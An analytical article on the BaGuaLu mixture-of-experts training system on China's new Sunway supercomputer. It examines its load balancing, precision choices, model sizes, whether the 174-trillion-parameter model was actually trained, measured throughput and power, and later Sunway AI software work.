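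The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the error that training minimizes. Chen, Li and colleagues describe a version that multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the average score the router gives it, and adds up the results. With four equally used experts, the penalty is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. If the experts' shares are 37.5, 30, 25 and 7.5 percent, and the router's scores match them, the penalty rises to about 0.30. This pushes the router towards equal shares but does not guarantee them, and the BaGuaLu team found that earlier balancing methods left some experts at only 30 percent use.

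BaGuaLu's method, SWIPE, gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens. It waits until the router has made its choices and then moves the surplus to experts that have room. As an example, take four workers, each with one expert and 100 tokens:

| Expert | Tokens chosen by the router | Tokens after SWIPE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 100 |
| B | 120 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 |
| D | 30 | 100 |

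Without SWIPE, the other workers wait while A processes 150 tokens, and D is busy only a fifth of the time. SWIPE moves 50 tokens from A and 20 from B to D, which cuts the time for this stage by a third. However, 70 of the 400 tokens, or 17.5 percent, then go to an expert that was not the router's first choice.

A common alternative is to cap the number of tokens per expert and let the surplus skip the expert layer. With a cap of 100, the same 70 tokens would get no expert. *SYMI* (2025) reports that such caps make models learn less well, and that the number of tokens going to one expert can change more than 16-fold within three training steps. A second-choice expert is probably better than none, but that depends on how specialised the experts have become.

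Chen, Li and colleagues state flatly that BaGuaLu's even redistribution damages the model's accuracy, but their reported experiments compare their method with three other systems and don't measure SWIPE's effect. Their claim is plausible, because a router can't learn a useful division of labour among experts if the system keeps overriding its choices. However, if imbalance is worst at the start of training, SWIPE moves the most tokens when the router's choices mean little anyway. The model might also behave differently after training when it processes a single text, because the expert a token is sent to depends partly on the other tokens in the batch.

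Better routing has since made a method as drastic as SWIPE less necessary. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed a procedure that needs no penalty. It adjusts a bias for each expert according to the expert's recent load, which makes overused experts less likely to be chosen. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) analyzes this procedure mathematically. One of BaGuaLu's developers later worked with a different team on a successor for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most commonly used to train AI. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the imbalance stayed below 1.2 times the even load in 97.1 percent of training steps. If no expert exceeds that level, SWIPE would have to move at most a sixth of the tokens, and usually far fewer.

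In the other 2.9 percent of steps, the imbalance rose to as much as 2.6 times. Zhai and colleagues argue that methods based on past loads can't prevent these spikes, because they set their corrections before the contents of the next batch are known. A spike can also fill a processor's memory and stop the run. In a test on 512 GPUs, each restart took 284 seconds, about as long as 16 normal steps. SWIPE should prevent such crashes, since it acts on the current batch and the memory needed for each expert's tokens is known in advance. BaGuaLu-2 keeps the router's choices and frees memory when a spike occurs, for example by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later.

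### A different precision for each type of layer

The new Sunway machine does arithmetic almost four times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, but using 16 bits throughout can harm training. Small updates are rounded, and gradients too small for the FP16 format, those below about 0.00000006, become zero or round up to that value. Their parameters may then stop being updated correctly. Typical gradient sizes vary between layers, so a format that is safe for one layer may not be safe for another.

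BaGuaLu sets the precision by type of layer. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, uses FP32. This layer mostly looks up stored values and does little arithmetic, so FP16 would save little computing time. The attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which include the experts, use two different FP16 schemes. FP16 schemes can differ in which values they keep at 32 bits, such as the stored parameters or the sums of many products.

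This combination made training 92 percent faster than FP32 alone. With a standard scheme that used FP16 for all the layers, the model's error did not fall as well during training. Mixing formats is still normal practice. Zhai and colleagues note that the router in current models typically needs FP32 to stay stable, while neighbouring parts use 16 or even 8 bits.

A gain of 92 percent is much less than the fourfold difference in peak speed. It would result if the work that took about 64 percent of the FP32 running time ran four times as fast and the rest took as long as before. The rest would then take up more than two-thirds of the new running time. This estimate is simplified, because 16-bit numbers also take less time to move, but it fits the finding that running one process per node helped more in mixed precision than at FP32. As the arithmetic gets faster, communication and other overheads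 take up a larger share of the time, so reducing them brings a larger gain.

### Supplying data and saving the model

BaGuaLu also has its own data loader, which supplies the nodes with training examples. Reading files can become a bottleneck at this scale, because a shared storage system slows down if tens of thousands of processes try to open files at once.

Some part of a machine this large is likely to fail during a long run, so the program has to save checkpoints, complete copies of the training state from which it can restart. Storing 174 trillion 32-bit parameters and the optimizer's two running averages for each would take up about 2.1 million GB. In the talk that 谢 and 张 reported, Zheng said that reaching the full storage bandwidth requires enough processes writing at once, spread evenly over the supernodes.

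The BaGuaLu paper contradicts itself about this layout. Its description of MoDa places data parallelism inside the supernodes and expert parallelism between them, but its passage on checkpoints says the reverse. The layout affects how hard it is to spread checkpoint writing evenly. Under MoDa, different experts are in different supernodes, so saving one copy of each uses the whole network. In the reverse layout, a single supernode could hold a complete set of experts, and saving only that set would leave the other supernodes' links idle. The MoDa passage is probably correct, since it explains the choice of layout and the team's speed measurements support it.

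### The software behind it

The team also had to write a library of more than 60,000 lines of code to run the basic operations of a neural network, such as matrix multiplication, on the SW26010-Pro. Nvidia supplies most of these routines for its own chips and has improved them over many years. Much of the Sunway library would need rewriting for a chip without the same grid of cores and programmer-managed local memory. MoDa would transfer more easily, but a network with different link speeds or smaller groups of nodes could change which layout is faster.

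## What was the 174-trillion-parameter model, and was it trained?

The BaGuaLu team reported results for models with 1.93 trillion, 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion parameters, but published a record of learning only for the smallest. For the largest, it published the speed of the training steps but nothing about what the model learned, so there is no evidence that anyone trained this model in the ordinary sense.

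### Where the parameters are

The experts hold nearly all the parameters. In the largest model, each expert expands a token's list of 4,096 numbers to 73,728 and then shrinks it back. This takes two matrices of 4,096 × 73,728 parameters, or 604 million parameters per expert. The model has three layers with 96,000 experts each:

3 × 96,000 × 2 × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 1.74 × 10^14

Each layer has as many experts as the machine has nodes, so each node presumably holds one expert from each layer, or about 1.8 billion parameters in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, these take up 29 GB of the node's 96 GB of memory. Across the whole machine, the experts take up about 2.8 million of the 9.2 million GB.

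A token that goes to one expert per layer uses those 1.8 billion parameters plus about 0.2 billion in the attention layers, which have four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices each. That makes about 2 billion active parameters, or one in 87,000 of the model's total.

This count leaves out the router, which may be unusually large. An ordinary router calculates a score for every expert from the token's 4,096 numbers, so with 96,000 experts it needs 393 million parameters per layer, or 1.2 billion in all. If BaGuaLu's router works this way, the model has more than 3 billion active parameters. Every node would also need its own copy of the router and the attention layers, which would raise memory use to at most 51 GB per node, and the model would still fit in memory.

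The same calculation reproduces the sizes of the other two models. The table's active parameter counts again exclude the router, which is small in these two models.

| | 1.93 trillion | 14.5 trillion | 174 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Experts per layer | 400 | 2,400 | 96,000 |
| Inner width of an expert | 49,152 | 73,728 | 73,728 |
| Parameters per expert | 403 million | 604 million | 604 million |
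| Active parameters | 5.6 billion | 6.7 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Published training results | Loss curve and speed | Speed | Speed |

The 174-trillion-parameter model has the fewest active parameters of the three. It has 40 times as many experts per layer as the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, but three layers instead of ten.

The 14.5-trillion-parameter model is harder to fit into a node. If each node holds one expert from each of the ten layers, it has 6 billion expert parameters, which would need 97 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The team probably could not have run this model without ParO, which divides the optimizer's data among the copies of an expert. With 40 copies of each expert on 96,000 nodes, ParO reduces the requirement to about 26 GB per node.

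The largest model's shape is better suited to a speed test than to processing language. Each layer works on the output of the previous one, so the model's three layers give it only three stages in which to process a text. But fewer layers also mean fewer All-to-All exchanges. Each token travels over the network as a list of 4,096 numbers however wide the expert is, so a wider expert does more arithmetic for the same traffic. This model's experts expand the list 18-fold, whereas a typical expert expands it fourfold.

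### The 500-step run

The team trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model for 500 steps on half the machine, and its loss fell to 3.46. The loss, also called log perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts the correct token. Since e^3.46 is about 32, the model was about as uncertain as if it had to pick from 32 equally likely tokens.

The dataset contained 17.5 billion tokens. *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) describes the Chinese corpus it almost certainly came from. The corpus has 111.8 billion tokens, of which exactly 17.5 billion accompany images in encyclopedia entries, web pages and product listings. M6 is a family of models from Alibaba and Tsinghua, and several of its developers also worked on BaGuaLu.

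The BaGuaLu paper describes the loss of 3.46 as near convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement, and cites M6 in support. But the two large M6 models reached lower losses, 2.297 and 2.253, which are equivalent to choosing among about ten equally likely tokens. The comparison is inexact because M6 also learned to restore masked text, which may be easier than predicting the next word. In addition, one of the two models had already trained on plain text.

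Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) provide a better comparison in *M6-T*. They used the same corpus to train models that write image captions word by word. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.645 after 500,000 steps, equivalent to a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. BaGuaLu's loss was 0.8 higher, although its model had more than a thousand times as many parameters. Yang and colleagues found that larger models reached a lower loss for similar amounts of computation, so BaGuaLu's loss should have been below 2.645 near convergence.

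Some of the gap may come from SWIPE, which overrides the router's assignments to keep the experts' workloads equal. Yang and colleagues found that even a milder balancing method, a penalty for uneven use, raised the final loss from 2.645 to 2.694. That increase is only 0.049, so SWIPE would have to raise the loss far more to explain a difference of 0.8.

The number of steps is not a fair measure by itself, because a step on 48,000 nodes can process a very large batch. The caption model processed only 64 image-text pairs per step, or 32 million pairs in all. Each pair had fewer than 128 words, so the total was at most about 4 billion words. BaGuaLu could have processed all 17.5 billion tokens in 500 steps at 35 million tokens per step. That is about 730 tokens per node, which is quite plausible, so BaGuaLu may well have processed more text than the caption model did.

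However, larger batches can't fully make up for fewer steps, because the optimizer adjusts the parameters only once per batch. Yang and colleagues used the first 500 steps for warm-up, during which the adjustments gradually grow to full size. On that schedule, BaGuaLu's run would have ended when the warm-up did.

The fall to 3.46 is also less impressive than it looks. Random guessing with the caption models' 21,128-token vocabulary gives a loss of about 10, and a model can lower that a lot just by learning which tokens are common. Later improvements are slower, and a loss curve can look almost flat long before training is finished.

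The run is still good evidence that the software worked. An error in the gradients or poorly chosen precision could easily have stopped the loss from falling or made it rise sharply. The description "near convergence" is wrong, but a steadily falling loss on 48,000 nodes was a reasonable test for a paper on parallel programming.

Other teams were already training models with a trillion or more parameters for longer. Yang and colleagues trained a 1-trillion-parameter model for 30,000 steps on 480 Nvidia GPUs and stopped there, citing limited computing resources and unstable hardware and software. In *M6-10T*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) then trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on the same corpus for 15,000 steps, which took about ten days on at most 512 GPUs.

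The team saved time by initially using one set of parameters for all 48 layers, then giving each layer its own copy and letting the copies develop separately. A step took 14 seconds in the shared stage and about 180 seconds afterwards, so ten days would allow roughly 11,000 shared steps followed by 4,000 with the full 10 trillion parameters. Those 4,000 steps alone would be eight times as many as in BaGuaLu's run. The team left open whether the model's size would help it with practical tasks.

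### How far the largest model got

The BaGuaLu team must have run at least a few training steps to measure the 174-trillion-parameter model's speed, so training did begin in a narrow sense. But Ma, He and colleagues (2022) include no loss curve or task results for this model in *BAGUALU*. In the abstract, they claim only that the system "has the capability to train" models of this size, and Ma and Zhai repeat that wording on their project page, *BaGuaLu*.

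The dataset was also far too small for the model. If the router spread 17.5 billion tokens evenly over 96,000 experts, each expert would receive about 182,000 tokens per pass to learn 604 million parameters. Giving each expert even one token per parameter would require 58 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times the size of the dataset.

By contrast, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a completed training run on Aurora, an American exascale supercomputer. The mixture-of-experts model has only 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as BaGuaLu's largest model. But it has 1.3 billion active parameters, not far below BaGuaLu's 2 billion, and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, 229 times as many as BaGuaLu's dataset contains. Each token goes to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, so the average expert received 500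 billion tokens for its 6.3 million parameters.

The Aurora run took about 635,000 steps, including 2,500 for warm-up, with 6.3 million tokens per batch. By the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. BaGuaLu's 1.93-trillion-parameter model would have needed about 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass through its data, or about one-fiftieth as much. The Aurora team used only 3,072 of the machine's 127,488 GPU units, so the difference came from how long the model trained, not the size of the computer.

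Vooturi and colleagues also tested their model on nine standard benchmarks. It averaged 67.0 percent, close to the 68.5 percent of OLMoE, a public model with the same architecture and training data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, it scored 47.3 percent, which is modest by 2026 standards but well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its MMLU score began to climb only after about 1 trillion tokens, or 57 times the size of BaGuaLu's dataset. A bigger model might improve sooner, but this gives some idea of how early in training BaGuaLu's run stopped.

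The Aurora team also ran three larger models, with up to 220 billion parameters, but stopped each at 100 billion tokens because it only wanted to show that its software could handle them. BaGuaLu's 1.93-trillion-parameter run was a similar demonstration, and the work on the 174-trillion-parameter model was even more limited.

### How "can train" became "trained"

The work reached a wider audience in June 2022, two months after the conference talk. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with 'brain-scale' AI model* reported that the team had used the machine to train a model with 174 trillion parameters. It also wrongly called the model "bagualu", which is the name of the software.

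Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* repeated both mistakes and credited the work to NRCPC, which built the machine. The conference programme lists the developers as working for Tsinghua, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Independent's *China achieves 'brain-scale' AI with latest supercomputer* (2022) more accurately reported that the machine "ran" the model, but confused the new Sunway machine with TaihuLight.

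The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* correctly reported that the team had trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model and shown that the system could support the two larger ones. It said that training models with more than 100 trillion parameters might happen soon.

The stronger claim appears in the researchers' own writing, not only in the press. In the Chinese abstract of their companion article of April 2022, Ma and colleagues state that they "trained" (训练了) a 174-trillion-parameter model. In the English abstract, they write only that such a model "is proposed". The Chinese wording is defensible if a few steps count as training, but most readers would take it to mean that a finished model exists. No published result supports that reading.

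### Is 174 trillion parameters "brain-scale"?

The comparison with the brain also came from the team, whose abstract describes 174 trillion parameters as rivalling the number of synapses (the connections through which neurons pass signals) in a human brain. The figure is within the range of published estimates of the synapse count, but that range is very wide.

One way to estimate the total number of synapses is to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) then halves the result, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. With 86 billion neurons, the average in *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), a total of 174 trillion corresponds to about 4,000 synapses per neuron. Neuron counts are uncertain too. The same review cites three studies of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded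 outer layer, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individuals within each study differed by 100 percent or more.

The number of synapses can also be estimated from their density, which *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) assumes is 660 million per cubic millimetre. At that density, 174 trillion synapses would fill 264 cubic centimetres. The human cortex is roughly twice as large, so it alone would have over 300 trillion. Some estimates for the whole brain reach 1,000 trillion.

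Computing power is no better a basis for comparison, since *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019) gives a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second for the brain.

Even an exact synapse count would not make the two numbers comparable, because a parameter is a single number and a synapse is a small biological structure whose behaviour depends on several properties. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (2025) reports that human synapses differ greatly in the size of the area that releases chemical signals and in the supply of signal-filled packets ready for release. Synapses also change with use. *On human nanoscale synaptome* has to model a synapse's shape before estimating how much data it would take to describe the synapse.

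The comparison also leaves out learning. A lifetime of experience has shaped an adult's synapses, but a programmer can add trillions of parameters to a model by creating more experts and filling them with random numbers. After only a few training steps, nearly all of those parameters would still be close to their starting values.

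## How much training throughput did the machine deliver?

BaGuaLu reached its highest training speed, 1.18 EFLOPS, with the 1.93-trillion-parameter model in mixed precision. The table gives the speeds for all three models. Utilisation is each speed divided by the theoretical peak of 96,000 nodes, which is 5.31 EFLOPS at 16 bits and 1.35 EFLOPS at FP32.

| Model | Mixed precision | Utilisation | FP32 | Utilisation |
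|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 1,180 PFLOPS | 22% | 647 PFLOPS | 48% |
| 14.5 trillion | 1,002 PFLOPS | 19% | 525 PFLOPS | 39% |
| 174 trillion | 230 PFLOPS | 4% | 198 PFLOPS | 15% |

FP32 has higher utilisation than mixed precision only because its peak throughput is much lower. Mixed precision is still 1.8 times as fast for the smallest model and 1.9 times as fast for the middle one.

BaGuaLu's utilisation of 22 percent is fairly ordinary for a supercomputer. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports training an image-compression model with 6.3 billion parameters on LineShine at 1.54 EFLOPS, or 15.7 percent of peak. It also lists other teams' results, including 55 percent on 12,288 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, 23 percent on 6,144 H100s and about 2 percent on 16,384 processors of the type used in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. LineShine's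 model has no experts, so it avoids the All-to-All traffic needed to send tokens to them. BaGuaLu reached 22 percent despite that traffic, which is a respectable result.

### Why the largest model was so slow

The 174-trillion-parameter model ran at a fifth of the smallest model's speed, although it has the fewest active parameters. The main reason is that no two nodes share an expert, so ParO could not divide the optimizer's work. Each node must update all 1.8 billion of its expert parameters at every step. With ParO, each node updates only about 20 million parameters for the smallest model and 151 million for the middle one.

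If the optimizer reads and writes about 30 bytes per parameter, each node has to move 54 GB per step for the largest model. This takes 0.23 seconds at the best bandwidth the BaGuaLu team measured and 1.2 seconds with simple DMA. Mixed precision does little to speed up the transfer, because the optimizer works mainly on 32-bit numbers.

The speeds in the table fit this explanation, since mixed precision made the largest model only 16 percent faster. Assuming that 16-bit precision sped up only the arithmetic, arithmetic took 19 percent of this model's FP32 running time, compared with about 60 percent for the smallest model.

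The optimizer may not explain the whole slowdown. With 500 tokens per node, a step would take about 0.5 seconds at the smallest model's utilisation, but the measured speed implies 2.5 seconds. The optimizer could account for the other two seconds only if it moved data much more slowly than simple DMA. The All-to-All exchange among 96,000 different experts, with its many small messages, probably contributed too. A larger batch would spread the optimizer's time over more tokens, so a model of this size could probably run faster than 0.23 EFLOPS if the nodes had enough memory for the extra tokens.

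### Counted operations and useful operations

BaGuaLu measures speed with hardware counters, which are circuits in the processor that record every floating-point operation. Its reported speeds can therefore overstate useful work compared with speeds calculated by estimating the number of operations as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The clearest example is recomputing intermediate results to save memory, which repeats the forward pass and raises the count from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The counters would then show 1.18 EFLOPS for a model training no faster than it would at 0.89 EFLOPS without recomputation. If BaGuaLu used recomputation in its speed tests, capacity estimates based on 1.18 EFLOPS would be a third too high.

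The router can also cause a discrepancy. An ordinary router would add about 1.2 billion active parameters to the largest model's 2 billion, so leaving it out would miss more than a third of the arithmetic. The optimizer has the opposite effect, because it takes a lot of time but adds very few operations to the count.

Many other teams calculate the number of operations from the model's design instead. Zhang and colleagues did this for LineShine and divided the result by the measured time. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), which describes image models of human brain tissue, also counts only the large matrix operations, leaving out the optimizer, the functions between layers and the steps that rescale numbers to a standard range. BaGuaLu's 1.18 EFLOPS and LineShine's 1.54 EFLOPS are therefore not strictly comparable, and LineShine's real lead is probably larger than the 31 percent these figures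 suggest.

### How speed changes with the number of nodes

When the BaGuaLu team increased the model size along with the number of nodes, training speed rose almost in proportion to the node count. This test, called weak scaling, is easier than strong scaling because the work per node stays about the same. Strong scaling divides a fixed amount of work among more nodes. In that test, 16 times as many nodes gave only 11.3 to 12.5 times the speed, or 71 to 78 percent of the ideal.

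This loss could be caused by even a small part of each step taking the same time however many nodes there are. If that part takes 2 to 3 percent of the step on the smaller number of nodes, it takes roughly a quarter to a third of the step on 16 times as many. Each further increase would then bring a smaller gain.

Training a particular model quickly is close to the strong-scaling case. Larger batches keep the nodes busier but can't fully make up for fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues report that a run on all 20,480 of LineShine's nodes reached a certain loss in 50 steps, whereas a run on 4 nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. With the same work per node, 50 steps on the full machine process as much data as 256,000 steps on 4 nodes, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger batches used data or computation efficiently.

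### From speed to training runs

At 1.18 EFLOPS, the machine performs about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP per day. The table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take at this speed, at the speed of the largest model, and at an optimistic 40 percent utilisation. Well-run clusters of Nvidia chips can reach 40 percent, but reaching it on the new Sunway machine would require almost doubling the best published training speed.

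| Training compute | 0.23 EFLOPS (largest model) | 1.18 EFLOPS (best measured) | 2.12 EFLOPS (40% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 years | 98 days | 55 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 14 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |

Using the whole machine, which has 102,400 nodes by Guo and colleagues' count, would shorten these times by about 6 percent at best.

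The machine's score on the HPL-MxP benchmark is a worse guide to training speed. The headline of TechPowerUp's *Chinese Exascale Sunway Supercomputer has Over 40 Million Cores* (2023) gives this score as "5 ExaFLOPS Mixed-Precision Performance". If that were the training speed, a 10^25 FLOP run would take 23 days instead of 98.

Pretraining the models in *Samples, Sources, Space* took 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP and 315,973 processor-hours on JUPITER, a German supercomputer with Nvidia chips. The team used at most 256 of those chips at a time for any one model. At its best measured speed, the new Sunway machine could do the same amount of arithmetic in about 22 hours.

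In practice, it could not train those models that fast. Each batch contained 2,048 images, so using all 96,000 nodes would mean splitting each image across about 47 of them, and communication would probably take much longer than the arithmetic. The machine can reach full speed only on models and batches large enough to keep all its nodes busy. Small research models often underuse Nvidia chips too. The JUPITER runs averaged about 83 TFLOPS per chip, or 8 percent of an H100's peak.

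### How many H100s is that?

The 96,000 nodes have a peak speed of 5.31 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 5,400 H100s at 989 TFLOPS each. BaGuaLu reached only 22 percent of that peak, which is about what 3,000 H100s would deliver if each ran at 40 percent of its peak, or 396 TFLOPS.

The estimate depends heavily on how efficiently the H100s are assumed to run. At the 23 percent of peak speed that Zhang and colleagues list for the 6,144-chip run, it would take about 5,100 H100s to match BaGuaLu. The figure of 3,000 is more useful for comparisons with AI companies, which have strong reasons to tune their software. That figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic throughout, but H100s can do some of the work at 8 bits and twice the speed, which would reduce the number needed. For the 174-trillion-parameter model, BaGuaLu's speed was equivalent to only about 600 H100s.

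Even 3,000 H100s would be a substantial resource for a university or public research centre. The H100 section of Jean Zay, a French scientific supercomputer, has 1,456 of them, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Several newer scientific machines are considerably faster, as the 16-bit peaks in this table show.

| Machine | Country | 16-bit peak |
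|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | Italy | 4.3 EFLOPS |
| LUMI | Finland | 4.6 EFLOPS |
| New Sunway machine, 96,000 nodes | China | 5.3 EFLOPS |
| LineShine, 20,480 nodes | China | 9.8 EFLOPS |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10.6 EFLOPS |
| CNIS | China | 21 EFLOPS |
| JUPITER | Germany | 23.3 EFLOPS |

The European figures come from *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). CNIS (China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer) appears in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerator chips each. That is a seventeenth as many nodes as the new Sunway machine has, but CNIS has about four times the peak 16-bit performance.

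Commercial AI clusters are far faster. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* reports that Colossus, a cluster belonging to the American company xAI, is believed to have a peak of 497.9 EFLOPS, 94 times that of the 96,000 Sunway nodes. The article doesn't give the precision, and if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the ratio at 16 bits would be closer to 47. Even at 15 percent utilisation, a cluster like Colossus could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in two weeks to a month, depending on the precision, while the new Sunway machine would need 2.7 years at its best measured speed.

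### What short tests leave out

These conversions assume that the machine can keep up its test speed for months, but the published tests are far too short to show this. BaGuaLu's longest published run lasted 500 steps on half the machine. If that run covered its dataset once, the arithmetic would have taken about 17 minutes at half the full machine's measured speed. The LineShine test lasted only 20 steps, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the last ten. Full-machine runs on scientific computers tend to be short. TaihuLight's record-setting HPL run took 3 hours and 47 minutes, according to *Sunway TaihuLight*.

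Hardware failures are the most obvious problem with a longer run. The new Sunway machine's failure rate does not appear to be public, but if each node failed once every ten years on average, a run on 96,000 nodes would lose one about every 55 minutes. If the program saved a checkpoint every ten minutes and took five minutes to restart, each failure would waste about ten minutes on average, five to restart and five to redo lost work. That would take up 18 percent of the running time, not counting the time spent saving checkpoints.

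Better software could reduce this loss. The machine also has between 6,400 and 11,520 nodes beyond the 96,000, depending on which count is right, and these could replace nodes that fail. But operators usually have to test such a system for a long time before it works smoothly, and nothing published about BaGuaLu shows that it went through such testing.

A training project can also take much longer than its processor-hours suggest. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model that trained on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips from 24 March to 13 May 2026 and used about 253,000 chip-hours. Running all 512 chips around the clock for those 50 days would have used 614,000 chip-hours, so the project used about 41 percent of that capacity, perhaps because some stages needed fewer chips or because there were pauses between stages.

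A training run of 10^25 FLOP would also require scientific users to give up the whole machine for 98 days at BaGuaLu's best speed. The government or the operator would have to decide that the run mattered more than everyone else's research. For comparison, the French language model Lucie 7B used 574,564 H100-hours over about three months, which *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* puts at roughly 5 percent of what the H100 section of Jean Zay can supply in a year. A 5 percent share of the new Sunway machine would supply about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP per year at BaGuaLu's best speed, so the 10^25 FLOP run would take more than five years.

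### Electricity

The only published power figure for the new Sunway machine rests on a single anonymous source. In 2021, The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* cited the source as saying that the machine had reached 1.05 EFLOPS on HPL at 35 megawatts (MW). Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* took the number from that article, so it doesn't confirm it independently. In 2022, The Next Platform still wrote that it "would love to see the thermals and costs".

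No official figure has appeared since. The Wuxi centre does not disclose the power consumption of its latest system, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores*. The TOP500 often includes power data, but the November list has no large new Chinese entry besides LineShine (TOP500, 2026).

If the 35 MW figure is right, the machine performed 30 billion FLOP per joule on HPL. TaihuLight achieved about 6 billion, and TOP500 lists 52 billion for LineShine, which draws 42.2 MW. Dongarra's figures for Frontier, an American exascale machine, imply 47 billion. An efficiency between TaihuLight's and those of the newer machines is believable, although a fivefold improvement over TaihuLight would be large for a related chip design.

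The 35 MW figure is suspiciously close to what scaling up TaihuLight would give. TaihuLight used 15.37 MW for 40,960 nodes, or 375 watts each. The HPL report gave a peak of 1.3 EFLOPS, which corresponds to about 92,700 nodes, and at 375 watts each these would use 34.8 MW. The designers may well have kept the power per node constant so that they could reuse the cabinets and cooling. But the source, or someone the source relied on, could also have simply scaled up TaihuLight's consumption.

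At 35 MW, the machine would use about 82 gigawatt-hours on a 98-day training run of 10^25 FLOP. At their rated maximum of 700 watts each, 3,000 H100s would draw 2.1 MW. Even if servers, networking and cooling doubled that, the H100s would match the machine's training speed with about an eighth of the electricity.

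## What AI work has been done on Sunway hardware since?

Researchers have kept using the new Sunway machine for AI, but mainly to speed up parts of the training process or to train networks for scientific problems. There is no public record of a frontier-scale training run on Sunway hardware. The largest language-model run with a published loss curve still appears to be BaGuaLu's 500 steps, which took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP if those steps covered the dataset once. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 17,000 times larger.

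### Faster routines for ordinary language models

Attention was an obvious part of the training process to improve. It requires a score for every pair of tokens in a text, so a text of 16,000 tokens needs 256 million scores, which fill about 0.5 GB at 16 bits each. A layer may have 32 attention heads, each with its own table of scores. Writing all 32 tables to a node's main memory and reading them back would take at least a tenth of a second, longer than the arithmetic would take at peak speed.

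FlashAttention, a widely used method, avoids most of this traffic. It divides the table into blocks that fit in fast memory, uses each block of scores immediately, and keeps only the running totals needed to combine that block with the next. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to the SW26010-Pro in *SWattention*. They work at the University of Science and Technology of China and at Laoshan Laboratory in Qingdao, one of the cities where the machine may be.

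Wu and colleagues' program divides the work among the six core groups and then among the 64 cores of each group, in blocks sized to suit the small local memories. It also loads data while the cores are computing. In the backward pass, it requests four matrices in the order the calculation needs them, so the cores can start when the first one arrives.

On texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, attention ran about 2.0 times as fast as the standard method at FP32 and 2.5 times as fast in mixed precision. The program could handle up to 16,000 tokens without running out of memory. Training a whole GPT-style model became at most 1.26 times as fast, as one would expect if attention had previously taken about a third of the training time.

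A second paper from the same team deals with a problem created by BaGuaLu's use of one process per node. Most programmers had written AI routines for a single core group. *PWDFT-SW* lists the small memory of a core group among the main obstacles to running quantum-chemistry software on the machine. A process that uses the whole node avoids this limit, but each operation then has to be divided among six core groups.

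A matrix multiplication cut into 4, 16 or 64 equal pieces doesn't divide evenly among six groups. With four pieces, two groups are idle. With 16, the groups need three rounds and are busy 89 percent of the time, and with 64 they are busy 97 percent of the time. But smaller pieces also mean less arithmetic per byte fetched.

*SwFormer* (Wu, Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) times different ways of splitting each operation in advance and uses the fastest. It can also merge small pieces. For example, it could combine 12 of 16 pieces into six double-sized ones, so the core groups would need two rounds instead of three. The original SWattention assigned each attention head to one core group, but a new version lets several groups share a head. This made training GPT-3-style models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters up to 1.27 times as fast as with earlier Sunway routines that used the whole node.

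The program can then reorder the operations. It identifies which ones depend on the results of others and gives idle core groups work that is ready to start. This sped up training by a further factor of up to 1.32. If both maximum gains applied to the same model, it would train 1.68 times as fast as before. Gains of this size, four years after BaGuaLu, suggest that the earlier routines left much of the chip's speed unused.

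Both papers' abstracts compare new Sunway software with old, and neither gives a node count or utilisation figure. The scale of the runs is also hard to infer from the model sizes. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter model needs 208 GB, which three nodes could store with little room for anything else.

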